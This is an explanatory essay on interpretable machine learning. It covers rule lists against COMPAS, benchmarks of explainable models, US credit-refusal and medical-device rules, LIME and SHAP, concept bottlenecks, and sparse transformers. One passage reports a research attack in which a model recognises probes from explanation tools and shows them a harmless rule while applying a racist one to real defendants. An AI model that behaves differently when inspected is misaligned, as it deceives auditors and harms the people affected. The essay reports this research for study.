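In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018), a computer scientist at Duke University, called it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Rudin had yet to find a high-stakes problem that needed a fully opaque model. The argument was mainly about data whose columns already mean something. Rudin wrote that simple models often do about as well as complicated ones when such data is well prepared.

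Interpretability can also make a model more accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, changing the algorithm altered performance by at most 1 percent on the same data. The bigger gains came from interpreting the results, finding errors in the data and reprocessing it. Benchmarks that fix the data in advance don't measure this benefit.

Rudin's main example was COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information, so if people mistype 1 percent of them, about 73 percent of defendants' forms will contain at least one error. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and a judge who cannot see the formula may not know to take it into account separately. Rudin did not think a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training, would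 solve such problems, because it only approximates the model.

Rudin set COMPAS against a list of three rules:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict an arrest.

For everyone else, the prediction is no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list and COMPAS had similar rates of false alarms and missed arrests.

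A program called CORELS found the list by minimising

(share of training cases misclassified) + *λ* × (number of rules)

If *λ* is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Trying every possible list of rules could take longer than the age of the universe, but CORELS uses mathematical results to eliminate huge groups of lists at once. It solved the Broward County problem in under a minute.

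The tie between the three rules and COMPAS suggests that courts were gaining no accuracy from a secret formula, but it does not test the rules against the best learned model. Experts designed COMPAS without a learning algorithm. It is opaque because it is secret, and Rudin thought it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. Rudin also cited two studies that did compare interpretable methods with standard learning methods, and the two kinds predicted rearrest about equally well.

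In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build an opaque model of loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's group submitted an additive model instead and won a prize. According to Rudin, it was as accurate as the opaque models.

### The Rashomon set

Rudin's explanation for these ties was the Rashomon set, which takes its name from a film whose characters give conflicting accounts of the same event. If *L*(*f*) is the error of a model *f*, and *f*\* is the best model in a class *F*, the set is

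{*f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + *ε*}

The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a small margin *ε* of the best. Limited data cannot distinguish between all these models, even if they make different predictions about individual people. Rudin argued that if the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that is simple enough to read.

The argument is a good reason to look for a simple, accurate model but does not guarantee that one exists. It is most convincing for outcomes such as rearrest, which depend on many things the data do not record, so very different formulas can be about equally accurate. When the data determine the outcome almost exactly, as in many physical measurements, the set of about equally accurate models is likely to be smaller and less likely to include a simple one.

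Simple models can also be slow to find. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, a 2026 paper that tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets, found that those designed to produce sparse models took significantly longer to train. Rudin accepted that interpretable models take more computation and expert time, but thought this extra effort was small compared with the consequences of a flawed decision about someone's health or freedom.

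COMPAS remained in use even though the rule list was free and seemed equally accurate. Rudin blamed the business model, since a company can charge for a secret formula but not for three rules that anyone can copy. Rudin proposed banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how well interpretable methods perform.

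### How the choice of data decides the result

The usual reply to Rudin is that the result depends on which datasets and columns a researcher picks. *XNNTab* (2025) reports that logistic regression scored 0.782 and boosted trees 0.815 on one dataset, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On another, the scores were 0.476 and 0.942. A researcher could use the first dataset to argue that choosing a readable model barely lowers the score, and the second to argue that it lowers the score drastically. But a decision tree, which people can also read if it is small, scored 0.844 on the second dataset, so much of that gap was specific to logistic regression.

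Koike (2026), in *BAM*, measured how much the pairwise terms matter in explainable boosting machines. Adding them raised the AUC for predicting diabetes only from 0.829 to 0.831, but cut the typical error for bicycle rentals from 99.8 to 49.4. The larger gain for rentals is plausible because the effect of the hour depends on the day; 8 a.m. is busy on a working day but quiet on a Sunday.

Koike also objected that the heat maps for pairs are often too jagged to interpret or compare with expert knowledge. The alternative in *BAM* allows only one smooth peak or valley per map and uses 15 maps in total. Its error on bicycle rentals was 66.0, so making the maps easy to read lost about a third of the improvement from using pairs.

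### The gap in 2025 and 2026

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark, gives a broader comparison. It uses 51 datasets selected by hand from 1,053, with most of the methods tuned extensively. It rates the methods on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of *d* points corresponds to an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). A win means a lower error on a dataset. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* copied the official ratings in June 2026.

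| Model | Type | Elo, 2025 | Elo, June 2026 | Expected wins against EBM, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | Readable | – | 962 | 14% |
| EBM | Readable | 1292 | 1272 | – |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1532 | 1433 | 72% |
| RealMLP | Neural network | 1569 | 1513 | 80% |
| TabPFN-3 | Foundation model | – | 1673 | 91% |

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) performs far better than logistic regression but loses to opaque models on most datasets. It trailed LightGBM by 240 points on the leaderboard and by 161 a year later, though the gap may have narrowed only because the other models on the leaderboard changed.

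Elo counts wins and ignores their size. The 2025 results for individual datasets show how uneven the gap is:

| Task | Measure | EBM | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | AUC (higher is better) | 0.840 | 0.837 |
| Customer churn | AUC | 0.924 | 0.920 |
| Credit card default | AUC | 0.784 | 0.785 |
| Airline satisfaction | AUC | 0.986 | 0.995 |
| Concrete strength | Error (lower is better) | 4.37 | 4.21 |
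| Diamond prices | Error | 612 | 519 |
| Noise from an airfoil | Error | 1.94 | 1.45 |

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) matched boosted trees on the medical and credit tasks, where Rudin's argument for interpretable models matters most. Its error was higher than that of boosted trees by 18 percent on diamond prices and 33 percent on airfoil noise.

The noise from an airfoil, a wing-shaped surface, depends jointly on the sound's frequency, the airfoil's angle and the thickness of the air layer along it. EBM can only combine two columns at a time, so more training won't close the accuracy gap. Adding three-way terms would be impractical because the pneumonia data would have 15,180 to choose from, and a flat map cannot show how three columns interact.

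Cheon, Joo and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov-Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions*, tried a different way around this limit. Their method gives each column a curve, adds up the results and passes the sum through another curve, which lets many columns interact. It then splits the model into single-column graphs, pair maps and a remainder, whose size it reports. On 35 tasks that involved predicting a number, it was more accurate than EBM on 21 and less accurate on two. On 32 yes-or-no tasks, the two methods were about equally accurate. Stopping at pairs therefore seems to reduce accuracy mostly on numerical predictions, though this evidence comes from the method's developers.

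The top-rated model, TabPFN-3, is a tabular foundation model, a large neural network pretrained on huge numbers of tables, many of them artificial. A user supplies past cases along with the new ones, and the model predicts the new outcomes without further training. Researchers still have a "very limited understanding" of how these models reach their predictions, according to *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026). *TabTune* (2025) put the models' usual advantage over boosted trees at two to four percentage points of accuracy.

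They are also quick to apply. On Codesota's copy of the leaderboard, TabPFN-3 took about five seconds per 1,000 rows on a graphics processor, while the tuned version of EBM took about 2,930 seconds on an ordinary processor. With default settings, EBM also took about five seconds in the 2025 tests, but its rating was 90 points lower.

*Beyond IID* (2026), whose contributors include TabPFN's developer, Prior Labs, compared 11 models on 142 datasets. Foundation models led on small datasets and when the test cases were a random sample of the same data. They fell behind boosted trees and conventional neural networks on very large datasets and when the test cases came from groups missing from the training data, such as a new hospital. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, had a higher AUC than TabPFN-3 on MIMIC, a database of intensive-care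 patients (0.819 to 0.792), but a lower one on a diabetes dataset (0.828 to 0.842). *Beyond IID* did not test EBM, so how EBM would compare with foundation models at a new hospital remains uncertain.

### Why images, sound and text are different

Columns such as age and temperature are useful because people have already decided what is worth measuring. Each has the same meaning in every row, and a doctor can say whether its curve looks right. In an image, each column would be the brightness of one pixel. Moving a cat slightly to the left changes thousands of these values, though it is still the same cat. A curve for a single pixel could not help much in recognising the cat, and a person could not judge whether that curve was sensible.

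Pairs of pixel values do not help much either. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, which form about 11.3 billion pairs, and showing even an eye or an ear takes hundreds of pixels. A single sample of a sound wave also means little by itself. Words have meanings, but these depend on the surrounding words, as in "not bad". Rudin accepted that keeping only a few columns, the usual way to make models readable, makes no sense for pixels, and looked instead to networks with interpretable parts.

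An opaque neural network can turn pixels into more meaningful features for a readable model to use, but nobody can fully check how the network produced them. People can also extract such features from images. The pneumonia data, for example, included columns for fluid around the lungs and for a collapsed lung, both taken from chest X-rays. The additive model could stay readable partly because someone had already interpreted the X-rays.

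## Laws that require explanations, and what firms adopted

A ban of the kind Rudin proposed would force firms to keep using interpretable models. A milder US rule has required consumer lenders to explain refusals since the 1970s. For medical devices, US law mostly requires manufacturers to show how well a product performs and lets them leave its workings opaque.

### The duty to give reasons for a refusal

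The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in lending, and Congress amended it in 1976 to give refused applicants a right to know why. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either give the main reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Saying that the applicant fell short of the qualifying score is not enough.

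The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, says in its official *Comment for 1002.9* that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", so a lender can't just pick a plausible reason from a standard list. But the notice can be very short. The CFPB thinks that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, and it doesn't require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted. For example, a lender can give "length of residence" as a reason, and the applicant has to guess that it was too short.

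### How a scorecard produces the reasons

A scorecard is a table that awards points for each fact about an applicant. Lenders typically fit a logistic regression to the records of past borrowers, divide each factor into ranges, and convert the weight of each range into whole points. If a lender chooses a scale on which every 20 points doubles the odds of repayment, an applicant exactly at the pass mark has about 5.7 times the odds of one who is 50 points below it.

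The CFPB accepts two ways of choosing the reasons. A lender can choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants who barely passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. The following scorecard is invented and has a pass mark of 200.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants | Shortfall, first method | Shortfall, second method |
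|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 55 | 70 | 85 | 15 | 30 |
| Card balances | 30 | 50 | 55 | 20 | 25 |
| Recent applications for credit | 30 | 42 | 45 | 12 | 15 |
| Length of credit history | 35 | 40 | 50 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 150 | 202 | 235 | 52 | 85 |

Under the first method, the main reason is card balances, and under the second it is payment history. Both answers are correct and legal. Even with a fully readable model, the "main reason" depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with.

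### Rules withdrawn or replaced in 2025 and 2026

In a 2022 circular on credit refusals based on complex algorithms, the CFPB warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which might be impossible with less interpretable models. In a second circular, in 2023, it told lenders not to rely on the reasons printed on the regulation's sample forms if those were not the real reasons. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on May 12, 2025.

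They were among 67 documents that the CFPB withdrew that day. As the National Consumer Law Center observed in *Federal Agency Interpretation*, the agency did not dispute the content of any of them in its notice. Its general policy was now not to issue guidance. The regulation still required accurate reasons, but the CFPB no longer had a published warning that giving them might be impossible with an opaque model.

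Bank supervisors also have guidance on model risk, the danger of losing money or making bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced the 2011 version on April 17, 2026. It treats complexity as a source of risk but doesn't require banks to avoid complex models. When a model's theory is hard to evaluate, banks can use "interpretability measures" or compare the model with others. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can act against unsafe practices. It doesn't cover generative AI, agents, or fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them, so a simple rule-based program like those of the 1980s would not count as a model.

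| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| Regulation B's duty to give specific reasons | In force |
| CFPB circulars on algorithms (2022) and sample forms (2023) | Withdrawn May 12, 2025 |
| Model-risk guidance of 2011 | Replaced April 17, 2026 |
| Bank examiners' guidance on credit scoring (1997) | Rescinded April 17, 2026 |
| Regulation B's "effects test" for unintended discrimination | Removed by an April 2026 rule, effective July 21, 2026 |

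Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the 1997 guidance among the rescinded documents. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports the last change, the removal of the effects test. Under that test, a lender could be liable for a practice that disadvantaged a protected group, even without intending to. Without it, lenders have one less reason to investigate what a model has learned.

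### How far lenders have moved

Lenders began to adopt machine-learning models before any of these changes. FinRegLab, a non-profit research centre in Washington, said in a 2021 press release that banks and other lenders were using these models to assess tens of thousands of consumers and small businesses a week. Machine learning was spreading more slowly in credit decisions than in other parts of finance. Americans opened about 55 million credit card accounts in 2023, roughly a million a week, so the models probably handled only a small part of the market.

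Five years later, FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models* (2026) reported that "a number of banks" had begun adjusting their modelling and compliance practices to allow for machine learning. Familiarity with the models still varied widely among lenders and regulators. This evidence is too vague to estimate a market share, but it suggests that many banks were still using older methods.

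The financial gain from switching is modest. FinRegLab's *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (2025) compared logistic regression with XGBoost, the boosted-tree method, on the same data. XGBoost improved accuracy by up to 2 percent and raised approvals by up to 4 percent in simulations. These gains could still be worth a lot to a large lender, and readable additive models might capture much of them. But the law doesn't steer lenders towards readable models, because lenders can also obtain reasons from opaque ones.

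Some firms have modified their opaque models to make decisions easier to explain. Equifax, one of the main US credit bureaus, sells a neural-network scoring method in which each factor can move the score in only one direction. Paying more bills on time, for example, can't lower an applicant's score, so it can't be a reason for refusal.

### How LIME and SHAP explain an opaque model

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, explains one decision at a time. It makes many altered copies of an applicant's data, runs the opaque model on each, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. It then looks for a simple model *g* that minimises

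Σ *π*(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + *Ω*(*g*)

Here *z* is an altered copy, *f* is the opaque model, *π* is the weight for similarity and *Ω* is a penalty for complexity. The result is usually a linear formula with only a few factors. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* describes how the formula's coefficients rank the factors that influenced the prediction, such as a patient's high blood lactate.

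SHAP, by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee (2017), adapts a method that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a team's winnings among its members. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction and adds the applicant's facts one at a time, using other people's values for the facts not yet added. Each fact's contribution is the change in the prediction when SHAP adds it, averaged over every possible order.

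Suppose a model uses only two facts, high card balances and a missed payment:

| Facts revealed | Average predicted risk of default |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| High balances | 14% |
| Missed payment | 16% |
| Both | 30% |

High balances add 4 points if SHAP includes them first and 14 if it includes them second, for an average of 9. The missed payment adds 6 or 16, for an average of 11. Together, these averages account for the full 20-point rise. Separately, the two facts would add only 10 points, and the other 10 come from having both at once. SHAP splits those 10 points equally between the two facts, so its explanation doesn't show the applicant that the combination caused half the rise.

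Calculating SHAP values for 20 factors involves about a million combinations, but a shortcut for tree models gives exact values quickly. A lender that uses boosted trees can therefore produce them for every refusal with little computation.

SHAP values also fit the regulation unusually well. In a scorecard, revealing a factor changes the total by the applicant's points for that factor minus the average for all applicants, whatever the order. SHAP values for the invented scorecard are therefore −30, −25, −15 and −15, the same as the shortfalls from the CFPB's second method. The CFPB also accepts any other method with results substantially similar to those of its two examples. A lender can argue that SHAP extends an approved calculation to models with interactions, then name the four factors that hurt the applicant most. The notice need not explain how a factor counted, so it looks the same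 as one from a scorecard.

### Tests of faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model actually did. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues built models designed to make these two explanation methods give unfaithful explanations. One model used COMPAS data and predicted rearrest from race alone. LIME and SHAP both query a model with invented cases, many of which look unnatural, such as a 20-year-old with a 30-year criminal record. The researchers trained a second program to recognise these cases and apply a harmless rule to them. The model still applied the racist rule to real defendants, but LIME's explanations pointed to the harmless one. SHAP was somewhat harder to fool.

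This attack shows that a model can have faults its explanation doesn't reveal, but most lenders aren't trying to deceive anyone. A more ordinary problem is that explanation methods disagree. Satyapriya Krishna, Tessa Han and colleagues (2022) found that popular methods often ranked different factors highest for the same prediction. The data scientists they interviewed had no agreed way of deciding which method to trust, and some used their favourite.

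The evidence from lending is more favourable. Laura Blattner, Jann Spiess and colleagues tested commercial and open-source explanation tools on credit models in a 2022 study for FinRegLab. Some tools reliably identified factors that had driven a refusal, though none was best on every test, and the results depended on how the lender used the tools. SHAP can therefore produce acceptable reasons if someone checks them against the model. Regulation B requires the reasons to be accurate but doesn't require lenders to check them this way.

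### What the FDA requires of medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of AI-enabled devices that it has authorised for sale. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorisations up to June 2026, including 335 in 2025. Some products appear more than once, so the list covers about 1,195 distinct products. Radiology accounts for 76 percent of the entries. About a quarter of the entries are scanners and other imaging machines with AI built in, so doctors may not notice they are using AI.

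The list has no field for the type of algorithm, so the share built on deep learning (neural networks with many layers) is uncertain. For *Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices*, Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues checked the public summaries of 1,016 devices. About 56 percent of the summaries mentioned machine learning, deep learning or convolutional neural networks (the type most common in image analysis). Another 16 percent gave no details about the AI. *AI in radiology and interventions* describes deep learning as standard in MRI, so most recent imaging devices probably use it.

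The FDA cleared 96 percent of the entries through a process called 510(k). According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the manufacturer must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market in intended use, technology and performance. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can use a route called De Novo, and later products can claim equivalence to that device. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence. None of the three routes requires a model whose reasoning a doctor can follow.

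Performance testing can be a good substitute for readability. In 2018, Michael Abràmoff and colleagues reported a trial of IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the image. The trial involved 900 people at ten primary care sites. The program caught 87 percent of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91 percent of those without it. The FDA authorised it that year through its De Novo pathway.

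Few devices have evidence this good. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* found that only 5 percent of 717 radiology devices had prospective testing, in which researchers plan the study before collecting the data. Across all specialties, Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials. Equivalence can also be a weak test, because some AI devices are descended from products without AI. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) found this for more than a third of those cleared between 2019 and 2021.

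Manufacturers and hospitals can add explanations voluntarily. *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* reports that post-hoc explanation methods dominate in clinical AI. For images, these methods often produce heat maps of the areas that influenced the prediction. Nishanth Arun and colleagues (2021) tested eight ways of making such maps for chest X-rays. One test was whether the map changed when they scrambled the network's weights. All eight methods failed at least one test.

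US law favours readable medical software in one case. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises health professionals can avoid regulation as a device if, among other conditions, the professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A modern version of MYCIN, with its WHY command, could plausibly qualify. But the exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so most products on the FDA's list could not qualify, however readable they were.

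### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is broader. It classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including scoring people's creditworthiness and, as originally passed, many medical devices. Providers must make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output, and must supply instructions covering its accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks. The people overseeing the system must be able to interpret its output correctly, and the Act mentions "interpretation tools" as a way to help them. This wording could cover SHAP, and the Act does not require the model itself to be readable.

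These duties have not yet taken effect because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). It moved the deadline for listed uses such as credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and the deadline for AI in products already covered by EU safety law from August 2027 to August 2, 2028.

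EU data protection law already gives people some right to an explanation. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract after an automated credit check, and in February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on her case. It held that a complex formula is not an adequate explanation by itself, but that telling people how different data would have changed the result might be enough. A company can work that out by rerunning an opaque model with altered data.

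### When a legal duty protects the design

The credit rule favoured scorecards while they were the easiest way to produce reasons. SHAP removed much of that advantage, though the law hadn't changed. A legal requirement protects a design for longer if only that design can meet it, as would have been the case with Rudin's proposed ban.

Regulators could make lenders' explanations more trustworthy by testing them. An examiner with access to a lender's model could take a sample of refusals, set the factors cited in each one to a typical approved applicant's values, and run the model again. If the model still refused most of those applicants, the stated reasons were not the main ones. Opaque models could pass this test, so lenders would have no new reason to replace them with scorecards.

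Even accurate refusal notices would not reveal errors like the asthma pattern in the pneumonia study, which made patients look safer than they were. Refusal notices list only the factors that counted against an applicant. If a credit model wrongly counted a factor in applicants' favor, thousands could be approved without receiving any notice of the error.

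## Neural networks built to be interpretable

Lenders and makers of medical devices mostly kept their opaque models and added an explanation or a test. Some researchers have instead tried to change the neural network itself so that people can follow at least part of its computation. Much of this work concerns images and text, where a readable model of the raw data is impractical.

### Concept bottlenecks

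A concept bottleneck model is a neural network with a layer of named concepts between its input and its answer. The first part of the network scores an input, such as a photograph, on each concept. The second part, usually a simple one, predicts the answer from those scores alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh and colleagues (2020) tried the design on 36,369 knee X-rays and 11,788 photographs of birds. The X-ray network graded arthritis from ten features that radiologists use. The bird network chose among 200 species using 112 yes-or-no concepts. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) gives "has a red wing" and "has a brown wing" as examples of these concepts.

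The design is attractive because a person can check and correct the concepts. If the network labels a brown wing as red, a birdwatcher can change the wing-color score and get a new prediction without retraining it.

Koh and colleagues trained the two parts together by minimising

(error in the answer) + *λ* × (error in the concepts)

A larger *λ* holds the network more strictly to the named meanings. The researchers chose the value that gave the most accurate answers while keeping the concepts accurate, which was 1 for the X-rays and only 0.01 for the birds. They reported competitive accuracy on both tasks.

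Later work raised doubts about where that kind of accuracy comes from. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) describes classifiers that received the correct concept labels for each bird photograph, but not the photograph. They identified the species correctly only about 37 percent of the time, while published concept bottlenecks typically exceed 70 percent. The published models must therefore use information beyond these labels.

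One possibility is leakage, which happens when a concept's score carries information beyond what its name describes. Suppose two species share every listed feature but differ in tail shape, which is not listed. The network can score "red wing" at 0.95 for one species and 0.85 for the other. A person would read both scores as yes, but the second part of the network can use the difference to tell the species apart. Training reinforces this whenever it improves the answer, and a low *λ* does little to discourage it.

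Koh and colleagues gave all training photographs of a species the same labels, even if a feature was out of view. This may also have let the network learn to recognise the species from the whole picture and then fill in that species' standard list of features. Its concepts would then look right without being the reason for its answer.

A strict bottleneck therefore loses accuracy if the list of concepts is incomplete, while a leaky one keeps its accuracy but gives an incomplete explanation. Later designs, such as concept embedding models, loosened the bottleneck by giving each concept a list of numbers instead of one score. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested several designs on artificial images of robots, so that the researchers knew which concepts mattered. In one test, the list of concepts lacked a relevant feature, the shape of the robots' feet. Even when a person corrected every listed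 concept perfectly, none of the designs beat an ordinary network. The concept embedding model's internal values still encoded the shape of unfamiliar feet, which a separate classifier could read from them with 99 percent accuracy, but the model made little use of this information.

### Softmax linear units

Language models cover so many subjects that listing the concepts in advance is a huge job. An alternative is to make the network's own neurons easier to interpret. Many neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things. This may be because of superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many of them.

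In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic changed the formula that determines how strongly each neuron responds. Under the new formula, called softmax linear units, the most active neurons in a layer suppress the others. This let people understand more of the neurons, with little or no apparent loss of performance. However, the researchers also found signs that the change had hidden some features elsewhere in the network, where they were even harder to interpret, so the network as a whole may not have become clearer.

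### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

Most language models are transformers, networks whose weights set how strongly one part influences another. In an ordinary "dense" transformer, nearly all the weights are in use and each neuron connects to thousands of others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make these connections easier to understand by removing nearly all of them during training.

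OpenAI researchers trained the models to predict Python code. After each training step, their program kept the largest weights in every part of the model and set the rest to zero. It kept all the weights at the start and gradually reduced the number over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. OpenAI released the models publicly.

To measure how readable the models were, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, a program searched for the smallest part of the model, called a circuit, that could still perform it. The program switched off the rest of the model by fixing each part at its average value. The circuit had to reach a loss (a measure of prediction error) of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 percent.

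The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. When the researchers switched off only the circuit for a task, performance on that task collapsed, which is good evidence that the model relied on the circuit.

One of the tasks is to end a piece of quoted text with the same type of quotation mark that began it. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) and the paper trace how the model does this:

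1. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another gives a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head, which moves information from one place in the text to another, uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark. It ignores the words in between.
3. The head copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text.
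4. If the value is positive, the model predicts a double mark. If it is negative, the model predicts a single one.

The full circuit has only nine connections. Its neurons and attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, so the researchers thought they might have been able to trace the circuit even without knowing the task.

In a harder test, the researchers used a circuit for closing brackets to predict the model's mistakes. The circuit determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list within a list. Two open brackets among 20 pieces of text give an average of 0.1, but among 200 they give only 0.01. The model should therefore make mistakes in long lists, and it did. An unmatched bracket in an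 earlier comment also caused mistakes. Dense models of similar ability made mistakes in long lists too, so the circuit had revealed a weakness shared by models that were not built to be interpretable.

The researchers picked these three circuits because they looked simple, and each took one person about a day to study. Even so, the bracket circuit was much more entangled than the quotation circuit, with 283 connections between its six channels and the rest of the model. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* took a broader sample, using a language model to describe when individual weights matter and then checking the descriptions on new text. The descriptions passed for 17 to 35 percent of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 5 to 9 percent in two dense ones. Sparse training therefore made weights several times more likely to be interpretable,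 but most still had no short description that passed the test.

### Why scattered weights are slow

Gao and colleagues report that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and to run as dense models of similar capability. If effective compute grows sixfold a year, sparse models would reach a given capability 2.6 to 3.9 years after dense models. The delay would be longer if better software and chips help dense models more, and current chips are already poorly suited to sparse models.

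According to the paper's appendix, the matrix units in Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, can perform about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip can perform about 60 trillion. The matrix units are fast because they load a solid block of numbers and multiply all of them. If 1 weight in 1,000 is in use, a block of 128 by 256 weights contains about 33 useful numbers and more than 32,000 zeros, so almost all of the chip's work is multiplying by zero.

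The slower units can skip the zeros. Based on these speeds alone, using them should be faster once fewer than about 6 percent of the weights are in use, because their speed of 60 is about 6 percent of the faster units' 989. In practice, the researchers found that it was faster only below 1 percent. Nvidia's chips also have a shortcut for weights that include at least two zeros in every group of four, but it can at most double the speed.

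Training is even harder to accelerate. The program has to calculate how every weight should change, including those currently at zero, before it can decide which ones to keep. It also stores running averages for every weight and starts with a fully dense model. The researchers had ideas for making each of these steps more efficient, but left them for later to concentrate on the science.

A chip designed for sparse models would narrow the gap but not close it, because the wiring needed to deliver each scattered weight separately would take up space that a dense design could use for arithmetic. The problem is therefore only partly what the computer scientist Sara Hooker calls the hardware lottery, in which an idea succeeds or fails because of the chips that happen to exist.

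Gao and colleagues concluded that their models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". They also had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In a 2025 LessWrong post with the same title as the paper, Gao wrote that the main aim was a fully interpretable model of moderate size, and that understanding even one as capable as GPT-3 could help researchers develop a general theory of how such systems think.

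### Bridges to ordinary models

A sparse model could also help explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate between their internal values at every stage. Training rewarded the pair for predicting text well when the computation started in one model and finished in the other. This pushed the sparse model to work in roughly the same way as the dense one, not just to give the same answers.

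The researchers then used the sparse model to steer the dense one. They showed both models text that began with a double quotation mark, found the sparse model's channel for the type of mark, and set it to the value for a single mark. When they translated this change through the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to end the text with a single mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect.

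Both experiments used small four-layer models, so it is unclear whether bridges would work on a large one. The researchers expected a sparse copy of everything a frontier model does to be too expensive, so they suggested copying only a narrow but important type of behaviour, such as deception. Customers would still use the dense model, so only the researchers studying it would bear the expense of a sparse one.

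### The concept layer in Steerling-8B

In February 2026 the company Guide Labs returned to named concepts on a much larger scale, releasing a language model with 8 billion parameters (the weights and other numbers a model learns), described in *Steerling-8B* (2026). The model is mostly an ordinary opaque transformer, although it fills in blanks in blocks of text instead of writing one word at a time. Just before the output, its internal values pass through a layer with about 33,000 named concepts and 100,000 unnamed ones that the model learns on its own.

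Because a trillion words are too many to label by hand, Guide Labs had a language model tag 44 million passages, grouped the tags into concepts, and trained a smaller program to label the rest of the text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes this method and a test of some of the concept names, in which people saw words typical of a concept and rated possible names for it. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people.

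The score of each possible next word *y* is a sum:

*ℓ*(*y*) = Σ *k*ᵢ (*K*ᵢ · *W*ᵧ) + Σ *u*ⱼ (*U*ⱼ · *W*ᵧ) + *ε* · *W*ᵧ

Here *k*ᵢ is how active named concept *i* is, from 0 to 1. *K*ᵢ and *W*ᵧ are lists of numbers the model has learned for the concept and the word, and the dot means multiplying them pair by pair and adding the results. The second term does the same for the unnamed concepts. The last term, the residual, is the part that neither group accounts for.

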